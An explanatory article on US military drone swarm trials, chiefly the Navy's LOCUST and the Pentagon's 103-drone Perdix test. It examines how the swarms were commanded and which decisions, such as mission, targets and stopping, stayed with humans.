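# US military drone swarm demonstrations: how they were commanded and what humans decided

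## What counts as a drone swarm, and which decisions a human can keep

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that adjust their actions to one another. The vehicles can fly, drive or sail, and they can be of different types. Since the mid-2010s, the US armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, have tested swarms in the air, on the ground and on the water. The Air Force has also dropped bombs that exchange target data with one another after release.

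Much of the appeal of drone swarms is that they could need fewer people per vehicle. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a figure of up to 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. In a swarm, one person or a few would be in charge of many vehicles. That only works if the vehicles can handle spacing, routes and dividing jobs without constant instruction. This is called collective autonomy, a group's ability to divide work or change its plan without a human directing each vehicle.

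Experts disagree on how many vehicles make a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some accept two and others want at least 40. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, puts the minimum at three. Size is a poor test anyway, because the entertainment business flies large groups of drones that aren't necessarily swarms.

### Why a light show can pass for a swarm

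A hundred drones can be arranged in a ring over a field in three ways. Someone can write a flight path for each drone in advance (or, less plausibly, a hundred pilots can steer them), in which case no drone needs to know where the others are. One computer can collect reports from all the drones, work out where each should go and send the orders. Or the drones can share their positions by radio, and each can compute its own place in the ring.

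A spectator could not tell scripted, centrally controlled and onboard-coordinated drones apart until something failed. If ten drones drop out of a scripted ring, they leave ten gaps. A central computer can direct the remaining drones to close the gaps, provided its radio links hold. Drones that coordinate on board can close them even after losing contact with the ground.

Choreographed light shows are a useful test case because they use far more drones than any of the US military trials. For the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones that drew the Olympic rings and a snowboarder. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rated that group's decision-making autonomy at zero percent because an external computer commanded each drone. In October 2025, a show in Liuyang, China, used 15,947 drones, each following a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*.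 In February 2026, the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones from a single computer, and about 25 more failed to lift off, according to the trade outlet DroneXL (2026).

The 33,615 drones flown over Dujiangyan on 20 May 2026 were probably coordinated by several ground computers, not by communicating with one another. The Guinness World Records entry, *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*, credits the organisers with "distributed control" of "a single swarm". GAO uses "distributed control" for drones that communicate and collaborate on the basis of shared information, and by that definition the show would be by far the largest real swarm ever flown. But DroneXL explains that most large shows split the drones among several computers, each of which coordinates a sub-flock, so the control is distributed across the ground equipment. Guinness mentions navigation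 algorithms but describes no coordination among the drones themselves, which supports DroneXL's explanation.

Some show drones may sense their neighbours well enough to avoid collisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a 2017 Chinese show whose operator claimed its drones had "independent thought" because a drone that fell out of step would land by itself. That is a decision of a kind, but it concerns only that drone's own flight, not how the group divides its work. They also warn more generally that an outsider who doesn't know the algorithms will struggle to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that do not cooperate. The same warning applies to military footage.

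Specialists also disagree about what counts as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a broad working definition, in which robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, exclude light shows, drones that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one operator. They reserve the word for a group that keeps a shared picture of the situation and reassigns its own work with no central controller or designated leader, and they say they have seen no such group anywhere. Bates runs a company that licenses software for this kind of coordination, so she has a commercial interest in the narrow definition. But she and Quick are right that a group with one controller has a single point of failure.

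Some builders avoid calling their systems swarms. Northrop Grumman's RISE was one of two rival systems built for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for urban combat. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE as "more accurately" a multi-robot system, because "swarm robotics" in the research literature typically means identical robots that are modelled on biology and communicate by pheromones or similar local signals. RISE mixes aircraft and ground vehicles on a radio network. The manager of another DARPA project, CODE, told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that his was not a swarm project.

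Under the broad definition, RISE and CODE both qualify as swarms because their vehicles coordinate with one another. A scripted light show does not qualify. A group controlled by one computer qualifies if the orders to each vehicle depend on what the others are doing.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) set out four command arrangements, from most to least centralised. He was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and later writers rely on his list.

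Under central control, every vehicle sends what it observes to one planner, which gives each vehicle its task. Air traffic control works roughly this way. Pilots fly their own aircraft, but all coordination goes through the control centre. A central planner can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy who destroys it cripples the group unless another vehicle can take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe one simple rule for choosing the replacement, in which the robot with the lowest tail number becomes the new controller.

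In a hierarchy, squad leaders sit between the top-level controller and the individual vehicles. Scharre's example comes from research on real-time strategy games, in which one layer of software agents ran the tactics inside each squad, the next moved the squads around, and the top layer chose when to attack. If one leader is lost, the other squads can continue. But orders take longer to reach every vehicle as the group grows, so the arrangement seems to suit small groups best.

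A swarm that coordinates by consensus has no leader. The vehicles message one another until they agree, by a vote or an auction. Suppose three drones have to inspect three buildings. Each drone bids its flying time to each building, and the lowest bid wins the job. If a drone drops out, the remaining two bid again for its building. Scharre thought this could work over low-bandwidth links, where a central planner would get too little data, although the rounds of messages take time.

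In emergent coordination, each vehicle reacts to its neighbours' behaviour, as starlings and fish do. The standard example is Craig Reynolds's "boid" model, in which every simulated bird follows three rules: avoid collisions, regulate velocity, and stay close to the others. The birds form a flock, though none of the rules describes the flock as a whole. The vehicles need not send each other messages, and if they send none, an enemy has none to jam. But a commander may not know in advance what the group will do.

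Sources disagree about how serious that drawback is. *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, is optimistic, arguing that whoever controls the rules each individual follows controls the flock. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli see no general method for getting from individual rules to a desired group behaviour, and they think prediction becomes extremely difficult once units act as a collective. The optimistic case rests on navigation and spacing, where the desired result is an orderly flock and failure is easy to see. It would be a mistake to extend that confidence to the choice of a target, because flocking rules do not help with it.

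Real systems are likely to mix these arrangements. Scharre imagined emergent coordination handling local tactics, a central agent directing the movement of larger groups, and people setting strategy. He also wanted swarms that could switch from a central plan to local decisions when they lose bandwidth. One common way for an operator to give orders is to pick from a library of behaviours that programmers have written in advance and loaded onto every robot.

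How a swarm is organised does not determine which decisions are left to people. A person can pick the target even for a swarm that has no leader. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe such a case, in which the operator chooses what to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm then selects which members to send based on distance and payload. In a swarm under strict central control, a central computer could pick the targets.

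### Six decisions to trace

For any trial it helps to ask separately who, or what software, settled each of these:

1. The mission and the area. Somebody sends the group out for a purpose and within limits of place and time. Crewed aircraft already work like this: a fighter pilot on certain search missions gets a "box" on the map and looks for targets inside it.
2. Which vehicle does what. For large groups people have little choice but to hand this over, since nobody can steer a hundred vehicles one by one.
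3. What counts as a target. This usually happens well before launch, and it can look like a technical chore. If an operator orders a swarm to look for "red things" (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's example), a programmer has to have defined a red thing first.
4. Which target is chosen. Several objects may fit the definition, and a person or a program has to pick among them or share them out.
5. Whether to engage. A commander can identify and select a target and still leave it alone. Scharre suggested that one controller might approve the use of force while a colleague set the goals and another watched the health of the vehicles.
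6. When to stop. A person can call the group back only over a working link. Without one, the group depends on limits that somebody loaded beforehand.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find the usual focus of debate about autonomous weapons, on target selection and the attack itself, too narrow because many people contribute to military decisions. A targeteer, the staff member who analyses and nominates targets, may put one candidate forward and drop another, so the commander chooses from a list that someone else has already shortened. The programmer who defines what the software flags has a similar influence over an operator who sees only the flagged objects. That operator may approve every strike without having helped decide what the software treats as a target.

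A decision that a planner makes the day before a mission is still a human decision, but it is based on what the planner knew at the time.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Officials and journalists usually reduce all of this to two phrases, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches them to categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human "in the loop" is semi-autonomous and engages only what a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage by itself, but operators can monitor it and halt the engagement. A third phrase, "out of the loop", describes a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person activates it.

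The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) applies the term "in the loop" to weapons that engage "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Two quite different attacks on a column of trucks could therefore count as "in the loop". In the first, an operator watches video, picks a particular truck and approves the strike, and the swarm only works out which drone is nearest. In the second, an operator designates the whole column before launch and the weapons divide the trucks among themselves, so no person chooses any particular truck. The category also includes fire-and-forget missiles, so a weapon can be "in the loop" even if nobody can change its course after launch.

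The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes a stricter 2012 definition to the Defense Department, which requires an operator both to select specific targets and to authorise the engagement. The looser wording requires only one decision. A press release that says only "a human was in the loop" could mean either.

"On the loop" has a different gap, because it describes a power to intervene without specifying whether the operator had the time, information or radio link to use it. This may not matter much with one slow vehicle, but if a hundred vehicles are reassigning targets in seconds, a stop command could come too late to be useful. Strictly, the phrase covers only the last of the six decisions, when to stop, and perhaps a veto over whether to engage. It leaves open who drew the area, who defined the target and how the vehicles divided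 the work.

### Three trials by date and size

The military swarms are small compared with the light shows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the count for Perdix, a small surveillance drone, and Taranta and colleagues give the counts for the Naval Postgraduate School and OFFSET.

| Year | Service or agency | Trial | Number and type of vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (year of the published account) | Navy (Naval Postgraduate School) | Fifty-aircraft flight | 50 aircraft |
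| 2016 | Defense Department's Strategic Capabilities Office, with the Navy | Perdix | 103 small drones, released in flight |
| November 2021 | DARPA | OFFSET, final field experiment | 174 vehicles: 84 in the air, 90 on the ground |

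## Launching and holding formation: the Navy's LOCUST trials

A swarm of small battery-powered drones has to launch quickly, because the first drones in the air can't wait long for the rest. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's science and technology office, worked on this problem in its Low-Cost UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Swarming Technology programme, or LOCUST. *LOCUST* (2015), ONR's announcement of the first demonstrations, said the aim was to launch drones that would "autonomously overwhelm an adversary".

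The main LOCUST aircraft was the Coyote, a propeller drone three feet long. According to Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* (2015), it weighs 12 to 14 pounds and was originally designed for crewed aircraft to release from the containers that hold sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. An ordinary Coyote flies under radio control or along a preset path. Neither method requires contact with other drones, so LOCUST had to add a way to coordinate them.

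### From the tube to the formation

The launcher is a bank of tubes, each holding one folded Coyote drone (The Engineer, *LOCUST displays potential for multifunctional UAV swarms*). It ejects the drones in rapid succession. Once a drone is clear of its tube, its front and rear wings and its rudders swing out, and a propeller unfolds at the back. Navy officials told Military & Aerospace Electronics (2015) that the drones then share information over a wireless network and use it to coordinate their behaviour. In the trials, they mostly flew in formation and changed from one formation to another.

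The launch rate matters because the first drone up uses its battery while it waits for the last. Electronic Design lists the Coyote's endurance as 90 minutes at 60 knots. If each launch took a minute, 30 drones would need half an hour to assemble, and the first would spend a third of its flying time waiting. At one launch per second the wait hardly matters, but a drone flying at 60 knots covers only about 30 metres between launches, so the group starts in a close line and has to spread out without collisions.

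The drones kept their own spacing. *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July* (Seck, 2016) quotes Lee Mastroianni, who managed LOCUST for ONR, as saying that the drones were "flying themselves", though an operator watched the flight and "can reach in and change things". People chose the mission and the area. They probably chose the formations too, since Mastroianni mentioned a series of flight profiles that ONR intended to fly.

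He didn't explain what triggered each change of formation. The operator may have ordered it during the flight, or the drones may have followed a timetable loaded beforehand. A timetable would make LOCUST more like a drone light show, although the drones still handled their own spacing.

It is also unclear which of Scharre's four command arrangements ONR used. Its announcement mentions only "information-sharing between the UAVs", which fits more than one of them. Neither ONR nor Seck describes a drone dropping out, so their accounts don't show whether the others would close the gap.

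### What flew in March 2015

ONR held the first publicised demonstrations at several locations in March 2015, according to Shephard Media's *ONR conducts swarming UAV demonstrations* (2015). ONR announced that it had launched Coyotes but did not say how many. In what it called "another technology demonstration", nine UAVs flew in synchronised formation. ONR described that flight as completely autonomous.

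ONR did not identify the nine aircraft that flew in formation. They may have been Coyotes, and a reader of Defense One could easily conclude that they were, because it introduces the Coyote just before describing the flight. But ONR's wording does not establish that the nine were Coyotes or that they were launched from tubes.

Mastroianni said that nobody had done autonomous swarming flight at this level before. He gave no measure of the level, so the claim is hard to check. He also called the demonstrations a step towards a larger trial in 2016, in which 30 drones would take off in rapid succession from a ship.

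### Thirty aircraft in 2016

The number thirty recurs in accounts of LOCUST in 2016, but it refers to different aircraft and different events.

| Date | Aircraft | Place | Launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2016 | 30 Skywalker X8s | Not given | Not given | Flown, with video |
| June 2016 | 31 Coyotes | Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | Tubes on land, about 40 seconds | Flown |
| Late July 2016 | 30 Coyotes | At sea | Tubes on a ship, within two minutes | Planned, unconfirmed |

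In *Thirty X-8's swarm for the Office of Naval Research*, Mortimer recognised the Skywalker X8, a foam flying wing that hobbyists also use, in a video of a flight with the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Under the video he described LOCUST as a tube-launched UAV, a description that fits the Coyote rather than the X8.

The trade site UAS Vision's item on the thirty-aircraft flight also mentions nine drones launched in nine seconds, without making clear whether both belong to the same event. It repeats Mastroianni's 2015 remark about unprecedented swarming as if he had made it about this flight. Atherton's *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones* describes a launch video in which one drone left the tubes every second. That matches the nine-second figure, but the figure can't be used as a launch rate for the thirty X8s.

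Flying thirty X8s in formation does not show that thirty Coyotes could leave their tubes, unfold and fly in formation too. It would have made sense, though, to test the coordination software on a cheap airframe while engineers were still working on the launcher.

The Yuma test is better evidence for that. On 24 June 2016, Vice Admiral Rick Breckenridge, deputy commander of US Fleet Forces Command, told a Pentagon audience that 31 Coyotes had left their tubes in about 40 seconds and then flown a series of formations and manoeuvres. That is roughly one launch every 1.3 seconds. Seck reported his account a few weeks before the planned ship launch.

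Later counts differ slightly. In 2018, the Arizona Daily Star reported a swarm of 30 Coyotes. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) credits ONR with a system "capable of launching 33 UASs in 40 seconds" (UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, means a drone). The exhibit gives no place or date for this launch, but the matching 40 seconds suggests that it refers to the Yuma test. The number launched is therefore uncertain by two or three aircraft, which makes little difference to the launch rate.

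### The ship launch

The plans for the launch at sea changed several times. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2016* (2016) reports that in spring 2016 Raytheon, which had bought the Coyote's maker the year before, spoke of launching up to 30 drones within one minute. In June Mastroianni told Seck that the drones would take off from the Sea Fighter, an experimental twin-hulled ship, off the East Coast. They would land ashore so that ONR could refurbish them without sending divers into the Atlantic to retrieve them.

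In July Rear Admiral Mathias Winter, the chief of naval research, said the demonstration would move to the Gulf of Mexico and allowed two minutes for the 30 launches, about three times as long as the Yuma launch took. He didn't explain the slower rate in his remarks, which UAS Vision republished from the magazine *Seapower*. Defense Daily's *ONR To Launch Swarm Of 30 UAVs From Ship* gave the date as the week of 25 July.

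No public report appears to confirm that the ship launch took place. Mastroianni had expected ONR to announce the outcome, so the lack of a report is some reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that ONR cancelled the trial. The Arizona Daily Star recalled the flight of 30 Coyotes without giving its location, so its account doesn't settle the question. The confirmed launch from Yuma doesn't show that the drones could be launched at sea, where the tubes would have been on a moving deck.

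Winter also said ONR could fly a flock of 30 drones and have four "break off and go do something and come back". This goes beyond holding formation, because a person or software has to choose the four and give them a job. Winter did not say who or what made that choice. He was speaking ahead of a demonstration about what the system could do, not reporting the result of a particular flight.

### How a swarm would overwhelm an adversary

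The military case for LOCUST is based on cost. Atherton explains that an enemy would use up expensive anti-air missiles on cheap drones, while the drones that got through completed the mission. Seck reports a price of $15,000 per Coyote, which puts the 31 flown at Yuma at $465,000. Officials hoped to lower the price to $10,000 or less, or at most $310,000 for the same group. ONR claimed that even hundreds of small autonomous drones would cost less than a single tactical aircraft.

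Cheap drones could overwhelm a defender only by reaching a defended place and threatening something there, so that the defender had to fire at them or let them through. Somebody would have to define the targets, and people or software would have to divide them among the drones. A convincing trial would also need a real or simulated defender, to show how many drones survived and how many missiles the defender fired at them.

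ONR officials described launches, formations and manoeuvres in the 2015 and 2016 flights, but no assigned target and no attack. Seck writes that a swarm could draw fire, gather intelligence and jam communications. Atherton recalls an earlier showing of LOCUST that included a simulation of drones blowing up targets on the ground. ONR left the simulation out of the launch video he reviewed.

The Navy's budget request of May 2017 supports the same conclusion. It credits ONR with launching 33 drones, then describes demonstrations "with military mission applications" as future work. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) repeats the passage nine months later. ONR had therefore demonstrated only autonomous flight, and "autonomously overwhelm an adversary" was still a goal for the programme.

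For the same reason, the trials show little about human control over force. ONR promised that a human would always monitor the mission and could take control. In a formation flight, that person's job is to notice faults or change the flight plan. Nobody had to decide what counted as a target, which target to choose or whether to engage it. An operator who can supervise 31 drones in formation might not be able to review 31 proposed attacks in the same time.

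### From formations to opponents and strike contracts

In a later Navy experiment, in February 2017, two swarms flew against each other at Camp Roberts in California. One came from the Naval Postgraduate School, which had separately flown fifty aircraft at once, and the other from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Chagoya's *NPS, Academic Partners Take to the Skies in First-Ever UAV Swarm Dogfight* describes aircraft moving into a "self-determined formation". The two teams used the match to try out different combat tactics.

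Each side launched ten small propeller-driven aircraft called Zephyrs, but two had technical problems at launch and could not compete, according to Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017). That left ten against eight. The failures show why a commander who needs a certain number of drones in the air would have to launch spares, but they are not evidence about LOCUST's tubes, because these aircraft were not Coyotes.

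In June 2018 the Navy gave Raytheon a contract for a new LOCUST prototype, with the work due by January 2020. UPI (2018) put the contract at $29 million and the Arizona Daily Star at $29.7 million. It came under ONR's Innovative Naval Prototype scheme. According to HigherGov, a site that compiles government contracts and budgets, the scheme is meant to take technology from level 2 or 3 to level 6 on the government's nine-level readiness scale. Level 6 means a prototype that works in a relevant environment, which is short of a weapon in service.

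The Navy budgeted separately for demonstrating LOCUST in military missions. Its February 2018 plan included about $3.5 million for the 2019 fiscal year, rising to $8.1 million in 2023. These planned sums don't show what the Navy later flew.

By 2021 the Navy was explicitly funding drone swarms for attack. In February it awarded Raytheon $32.9 million for "Autonomous Swarm/Strike – Loitering Munitions", according to a contract notice on HigherGov. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and then attack by crashing into it. The contract covered Block 3, a newer version of the Coyote, which was to launch from uncrewed boats and an uncrewed underwater vessel for reconnaissance and precision strikes. Raytheon was to build on the earlier naval prototype.

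In 2023, the Navy awarded Raytheon a larger contract, worth $147 million, for a modified Coyote. DefenseScoop's *Raytheon awarded $147M Navy contract for modified Coyote drone* reported that the work included flight tests and operational demonstrations and was expected to finish by December 2024. ONR did not respond to the outlet's questions about its plans. The contract descriptions show that the Navy wanted Coyotes that could strike, but they are not test results and don't show how many drones attacked together or who chose the targets.

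In June 2025, Navy engineers at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland also demonstrated software that helps people plan, before launch, which swarm or other group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to use. The software simulates different combinations of drones, sensors and arrangements to help planners find a group that can achieve the mission's goals, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025).

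## Coordination without a lead drone: the 103 Perdix

On 26 October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix over the China Lake weapons station in California. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new military uses for existing technology, ran the test with Naval Air Systems Command. ONR had left it unclear how LOCUST was commanded, but the Strategic Capabilities Office said that no drone led the Perdix group, that every drone communicated with every other, and that the drones jointly determined how to carry out a mission.

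News outlets disagree about the date of the test. The Department of Defense (2017) announced it on 9 January 2017 and said only that it had taken place in October. Defense Media Network's *DOD Successfully Demonstrates Aerial Autonomous Drone Swarm* gives 16 October and credits that announcement. The test almost certainly took place on 26 October. That is the recording date in the footage's entry on DVIDS, the military media archive, titled *Perdix Swarm Demo Oct. 2016* (2017), and Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* gives the same day.

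Sources also differ slightly on the numbers. Popular Science mentions only two fighters, but the Pentagon and CBS, whose crew filmed the test, both counted three. In the CBS broadcast, 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, someone at the site calls out 104 drones in the swarm, one more than the official figure.

### From the flare dispenser to the swarm

Fighters carry flare dispensers to eject burning decoys that draw off heat-seeking missiles. An ordinary fighter can carry a drone that fits into one of these dispensers, but the drone has to be tiny. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, a Perdix weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of 30 centimetres. It weighs about a twentieth as much as a Coyote and can fly for a little over 20 minutes, compared with the Coyote's 90.

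Each drone leaves the fighter inside a carbon-fibre canister, which shields it from the wind and then separates. A month before the test, William Roper, the office's director, described the next steps in Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (2016). The drone starts up, steadies itself in flight and opens radio links to the others. The group then has its mission, and "all the user has to talk to is the swarm".

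According to the Department of Defense, the Perdix drones were ejected at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, with "large shocks". At that temperature, Mach 0.6 is about 195 metres per second, or 380 knots. The fact sheet lists a flying speed of 40 to 60 knots or more, so a Perdix has to lose most of its speed before it can fly normally. CBS News' *Preview* overstates the jets' speed as "almost the speed of sound".

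The fighters' speed also scatters the drones. Coyotes launched from their tubes a second apart start about 30 metres from one another, but a fighter at Mach 0.6 covers nearly 200 metres in that time. Three fighters released the Perdix, so the drones had to find one another over a wide area before they could act as a group. The 60 Minutes crew filmed them forming a tighter swarm as they descended.

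### Four missions over the desert

In the video the Pentagon released, the drones flew four missions, according to IBTimes' *Military Drones*. In the first three they gathered over a target, and in the fourth they formed a circle about 100 metres wide. Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* describes them circling a point from 100 metres away, which would make the circle 200 metres wide. IBTimes describes the drones as hovering over the targets, but a Perdix has fixed wings and must keep moving to stay up, so they would have had to circle.

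The "targets" seem to have been points for the drones to reach. Popular Science calls them waypoints. None of the accounts reports a weapon on board or an attack, real or simulated.

60 Minutes describes the mission differently, saying that people on the ground told the drones to patrol a three-square-mile area. Both descriptions could be true if the points lay inside that area.

The Pentagon said the drones demonstrated "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". It didn't define these terms, but Roper's remarks and press reports give a fair idea of what they mean in practice.

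Collective decision-making means that the group receives one job and divides it up. Before the big test, 60 Minutes watched eight Perdix on a computer screen. The team had told them to fly down a road but hadn't assigned a stretch of it to each drone. Roper said the drones radioed their positions and what they were doing to one another "many, many times a second" while they were first dividing the work. He wanted them to settle on "a good enough solution" and act on it rather than search for the best one. According to IBTimes, the drones also decided together when one mission was complete and then flew on to the next.

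In adaptive formation flying, a drone's place in the formation depends on where the others are and changes as more of them arrive. This matters after a drop from three fighters because the drones don't all reach the formation at once.

Self-healing means that the remaining drones take over the work of any that drop out. IBTimes reports that several drones crashed during the test and that the group rearranges itself to cover such losses. But it doesn't link any crash to a specific rearrangement, which a viewer could easily miss with a hundred drones in the air.

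### How five drones can replace a lost one without a leader

The Perdix algorithm is not public, so the following example shows one way a leaderless group can divide up work, which may differ from how the Perdix software does it.

Five drones, A to E, have to watch three points: north, centre and south. Each drone carries a copy of the same list, which gives every drone's flying time to every point. Each also carries the same rule:

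1. Find the shortest flying time between a free drone and an empty point, and assign that drone to that point. Repeat until every point has one drone.
2. Take the drones left over in alphabetical order, and assign each to the nearest point that has fewer than two.

| Drone | Seconds to north | Seconds to centre | Seconds to south | First assignment | After C drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 90 | North | North |
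| B | 30 | 40 | 80 | North | Centre |
| C | 60 | 10 | 50 | Centre | (lost) |
| D | 90 | 50 | 30 | South | South |
| E | 80 | 60 | 40 | South | South |

C is closest to the centre and takes it. A takes the north and D the south. B and E are left over, so B joins A and E joins D.

Now suppose C fails before the others have moved far. Its messages stop, and after a short silence the other four delete it from their lists and run the rule again. A still takes the north and D the south. B can reach the empty centre in 40 seconds, while E would need 60, so B takes it. E is left over and stays in the south.

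All four drones did the same calculation on the same list, so each one determined that B would go to the centre and the other three didn't have to. No one told B to move, and the operator didn't need to be watching.

The method fails if the lists differ. If B still has C on its list, B will stay in the north while the other three leave the centre to it, so no drone will cover the centre until B's list is updated. Frequent messages keep such gaps short.

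Messages between the drones also use up radio capacity. If each drone broadcast its position ten times a second (an invented figure), 103 drones would send about 1,000 messages a second, and 1,000 drones would send 10,000. Missy Cummings, a former F/A-18 pilot who then directed Duke University's robotics programme, told Smithsonian magazine that the size of a swarm had no theoretical limit but was limited in practice by bandwidth.

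Of Scharre's four arrangements, coordination by consensus best fits the public description of Perdix, because the drones radioed what they were doing to each other. Roper compared them to "swarms in nature", which sounds more like emergent coordination, but starlings don't announce their plans to the whole flock. Because the drones depend on their radios to agree, jamming could be a serious problem even for a group with no leader to shoot down.

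### What people chose and what the drones chose

People chose when and where to release the drones, the points they would fly to and the order of their missions. The drones determined which drone went where, how to space themselves and, if IBTimes is right, when to move on to the next mission. It isn't clear whether the operators loaded the whole sequence before the drop or sent each mission by radio during the flight.

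The fact sheet compares the operator to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as surveilling a field, while the drones decide how best to run them. Cummings described a playbook as a way for a person to tell a team of robots what to do without typing code. Programmers write the behaviour for each play in advance, so they decide what the operator can ask for.

A Perdix can't change its play. The Strategic Capabilities Office argued that this lets operators predict the swarm's behaviour without micromanaging it. That's true of the overall result but not of each drone. In the example above, an operator could predict that every point would have a drone, but would have to run the calculation to know that B would end up in the centre. Mary Walsh, who produced the CBS report, noticed this unpredictability when her crew tried to film Perdix. In CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*, she says that the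 drones fly unpredictably and that "even the technicians can't control where they're going".

For a surveillance flight this hardly matters, as long as the drones avoid collisions and cover the area. It would matter more if the drones carried different payloads, or if one of them had to stay away from a particular place. The operator would then need a play that included those limits.

The public accounts contain little about how to stop the swarm. The broadcast of the 103-drone test ends with the drones running out of battery. A Perdix can't stay up for much longer than 20 minutes, even if it loses contact with its operator and a recall order fails.

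### "One distributed brain" and humans "in the loop"

Roper said in the Pentagon's announcement that the drones share "one distributed brain for decision-making". He also stressed that humans will "always be in the loop" in the department's future battle network. These statements don't contradict each other, because the first is about how the drones make decisions together and the second is about the role of humans in the future network.

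The "brain" is a metaphor. Each drone ran its own software on information it exchanged with the others, and no single computer was in charge. At China Lake, the drones decided together how to divide the work. IBTimes wrote that they needed "no human control", which leaves out the people who set the missions.

Roper's remark about the loop referred to the future network, not the October flight. The phrase concerns who selects what a weapon engages, and the Perdix engaged nothing, so their flight couldn't test that kind of control. A person selected the missions, but nobody approved each drone's assignment. Approving each one would have defeated the purpose, since the advantage Roper described was dividing the work "faster than a human would sort it out".

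60 Minutes reported that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed only humans would make life-or-death decisions. The Pentagon directive quoted in the programme is looser. It requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the quoted passage doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticised the broadcast for not pressing officials harder on the ethics of autonomous warfare.

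Roper described a possible mission in which fugitives could have fled down any of several roads. He said an operator could tell the swarm to search all the roads and tell it what to look for. The drones would divide the roads among themselves, and a drone that found a match could send back a picture and leave the next step to a person. Armed drones would also need a rule about who decides to use their weapons, but the China Lake test didn't involve armed drones.

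The office described Perdix as a drone for low-altitude intelligence and surveillance "and other missions". 60 Minutes suggested that Perdix could also act as decoys or jam enemy radar. Smithsonian magazine speculated that they could fly into the engines of enemy aircraft or carry explosives into buildings.

### From a student project to a fighter jet

Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed and flew the first version of Perdix in a two-semester course, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *70 Innovations Over Seventy Years* (2021). University faculty taught the course with staff from the laboratory, which is MIT's defence research centre. Smithsonian magazine dates the student drone to 2010, while AIN's *Pentagon Demonstrates 'Swarming' of Micro Drones* gives 2011. Vice reports that the students intended it for environmental monitoring.

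Lincoln Laboratory began adapting the design for military use in 2013. Its engineers added smaller avionics, an aircraft launch system, radios, autonomous flight software and swappable payloads. By then, the students had shown that their folding-wing aircraft could survive a launch load of 300 times the force of gravity, according to Smithsonian magazine.

The Air Force Test Pilot School made the first drops of Perdix from a fighter in September 2014, releasing the drones from F-16 flare canisters at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A year later the drones flew 90 missions in Alaska during Northern Edge, a large US military exercise. Some were surveillance flights over land and sea, and one involved a swarm of 20, about a fifth the size of the China Lake swarm.

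Roper told Defense One that during the exercise his team could take the results of one flight, alter the software and fly again the next day. The drone's parts all came from commercial suppliers, many of them driven by the smartphone industry, so the team could buy better components as they appeared. By September 2016 it had flown Perdix more than 500 times, about 300 of them from aircraft. Vice put the cost of the programme at a few tens of millions of dollars, less than the price of one new fighter.

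Accounts differ on which version flew in October. Defense One reported in September that the programme was on its seventh generation, but the Pentagon later said that the China Lake drones belonged to the sixth. The fact sheet describes the seventh generation as a design still in progress, which probably explains the difference. The sixth had an improved canister and replaced the earlier 3D-printed fuselage with an injection-moulded one, which is better suited to production in large numbers.

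### The plan for a thousand drones

The Strategic Capabilities Office wanted companies to build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000. It was working with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, to find manufacturers that could copy Lincoln Laboratory's design accurately. The goal in the fact sheet is 1,000 drones "this year", apparently meaning 2017. 60 Minutes reported that Perdix could become operational that year.

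Reliability would partly determine whether the Air Force wanted the drones. Roper had said in September 2016 that his office needed many more drops before it could give the Air Force a reliability rating, and that a low rating would rule Perdix out for a critical mission such as finding a target quickly. He expected to decide at the end of the next fiscal year, in September 2017, whether the programme was ready to move to the Air Force.

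The Pentagon said the October test of 103 drones had "confirmed the reliability" of the design. But it published no rating and did not say how many drones failed to join the swarm or crashed early, which the Air Force would have needed to know. Roper was confident on 60 Minutes that Perdix had passed its "final exam", although the programme noted that his team still had "reams of data" to analyse.

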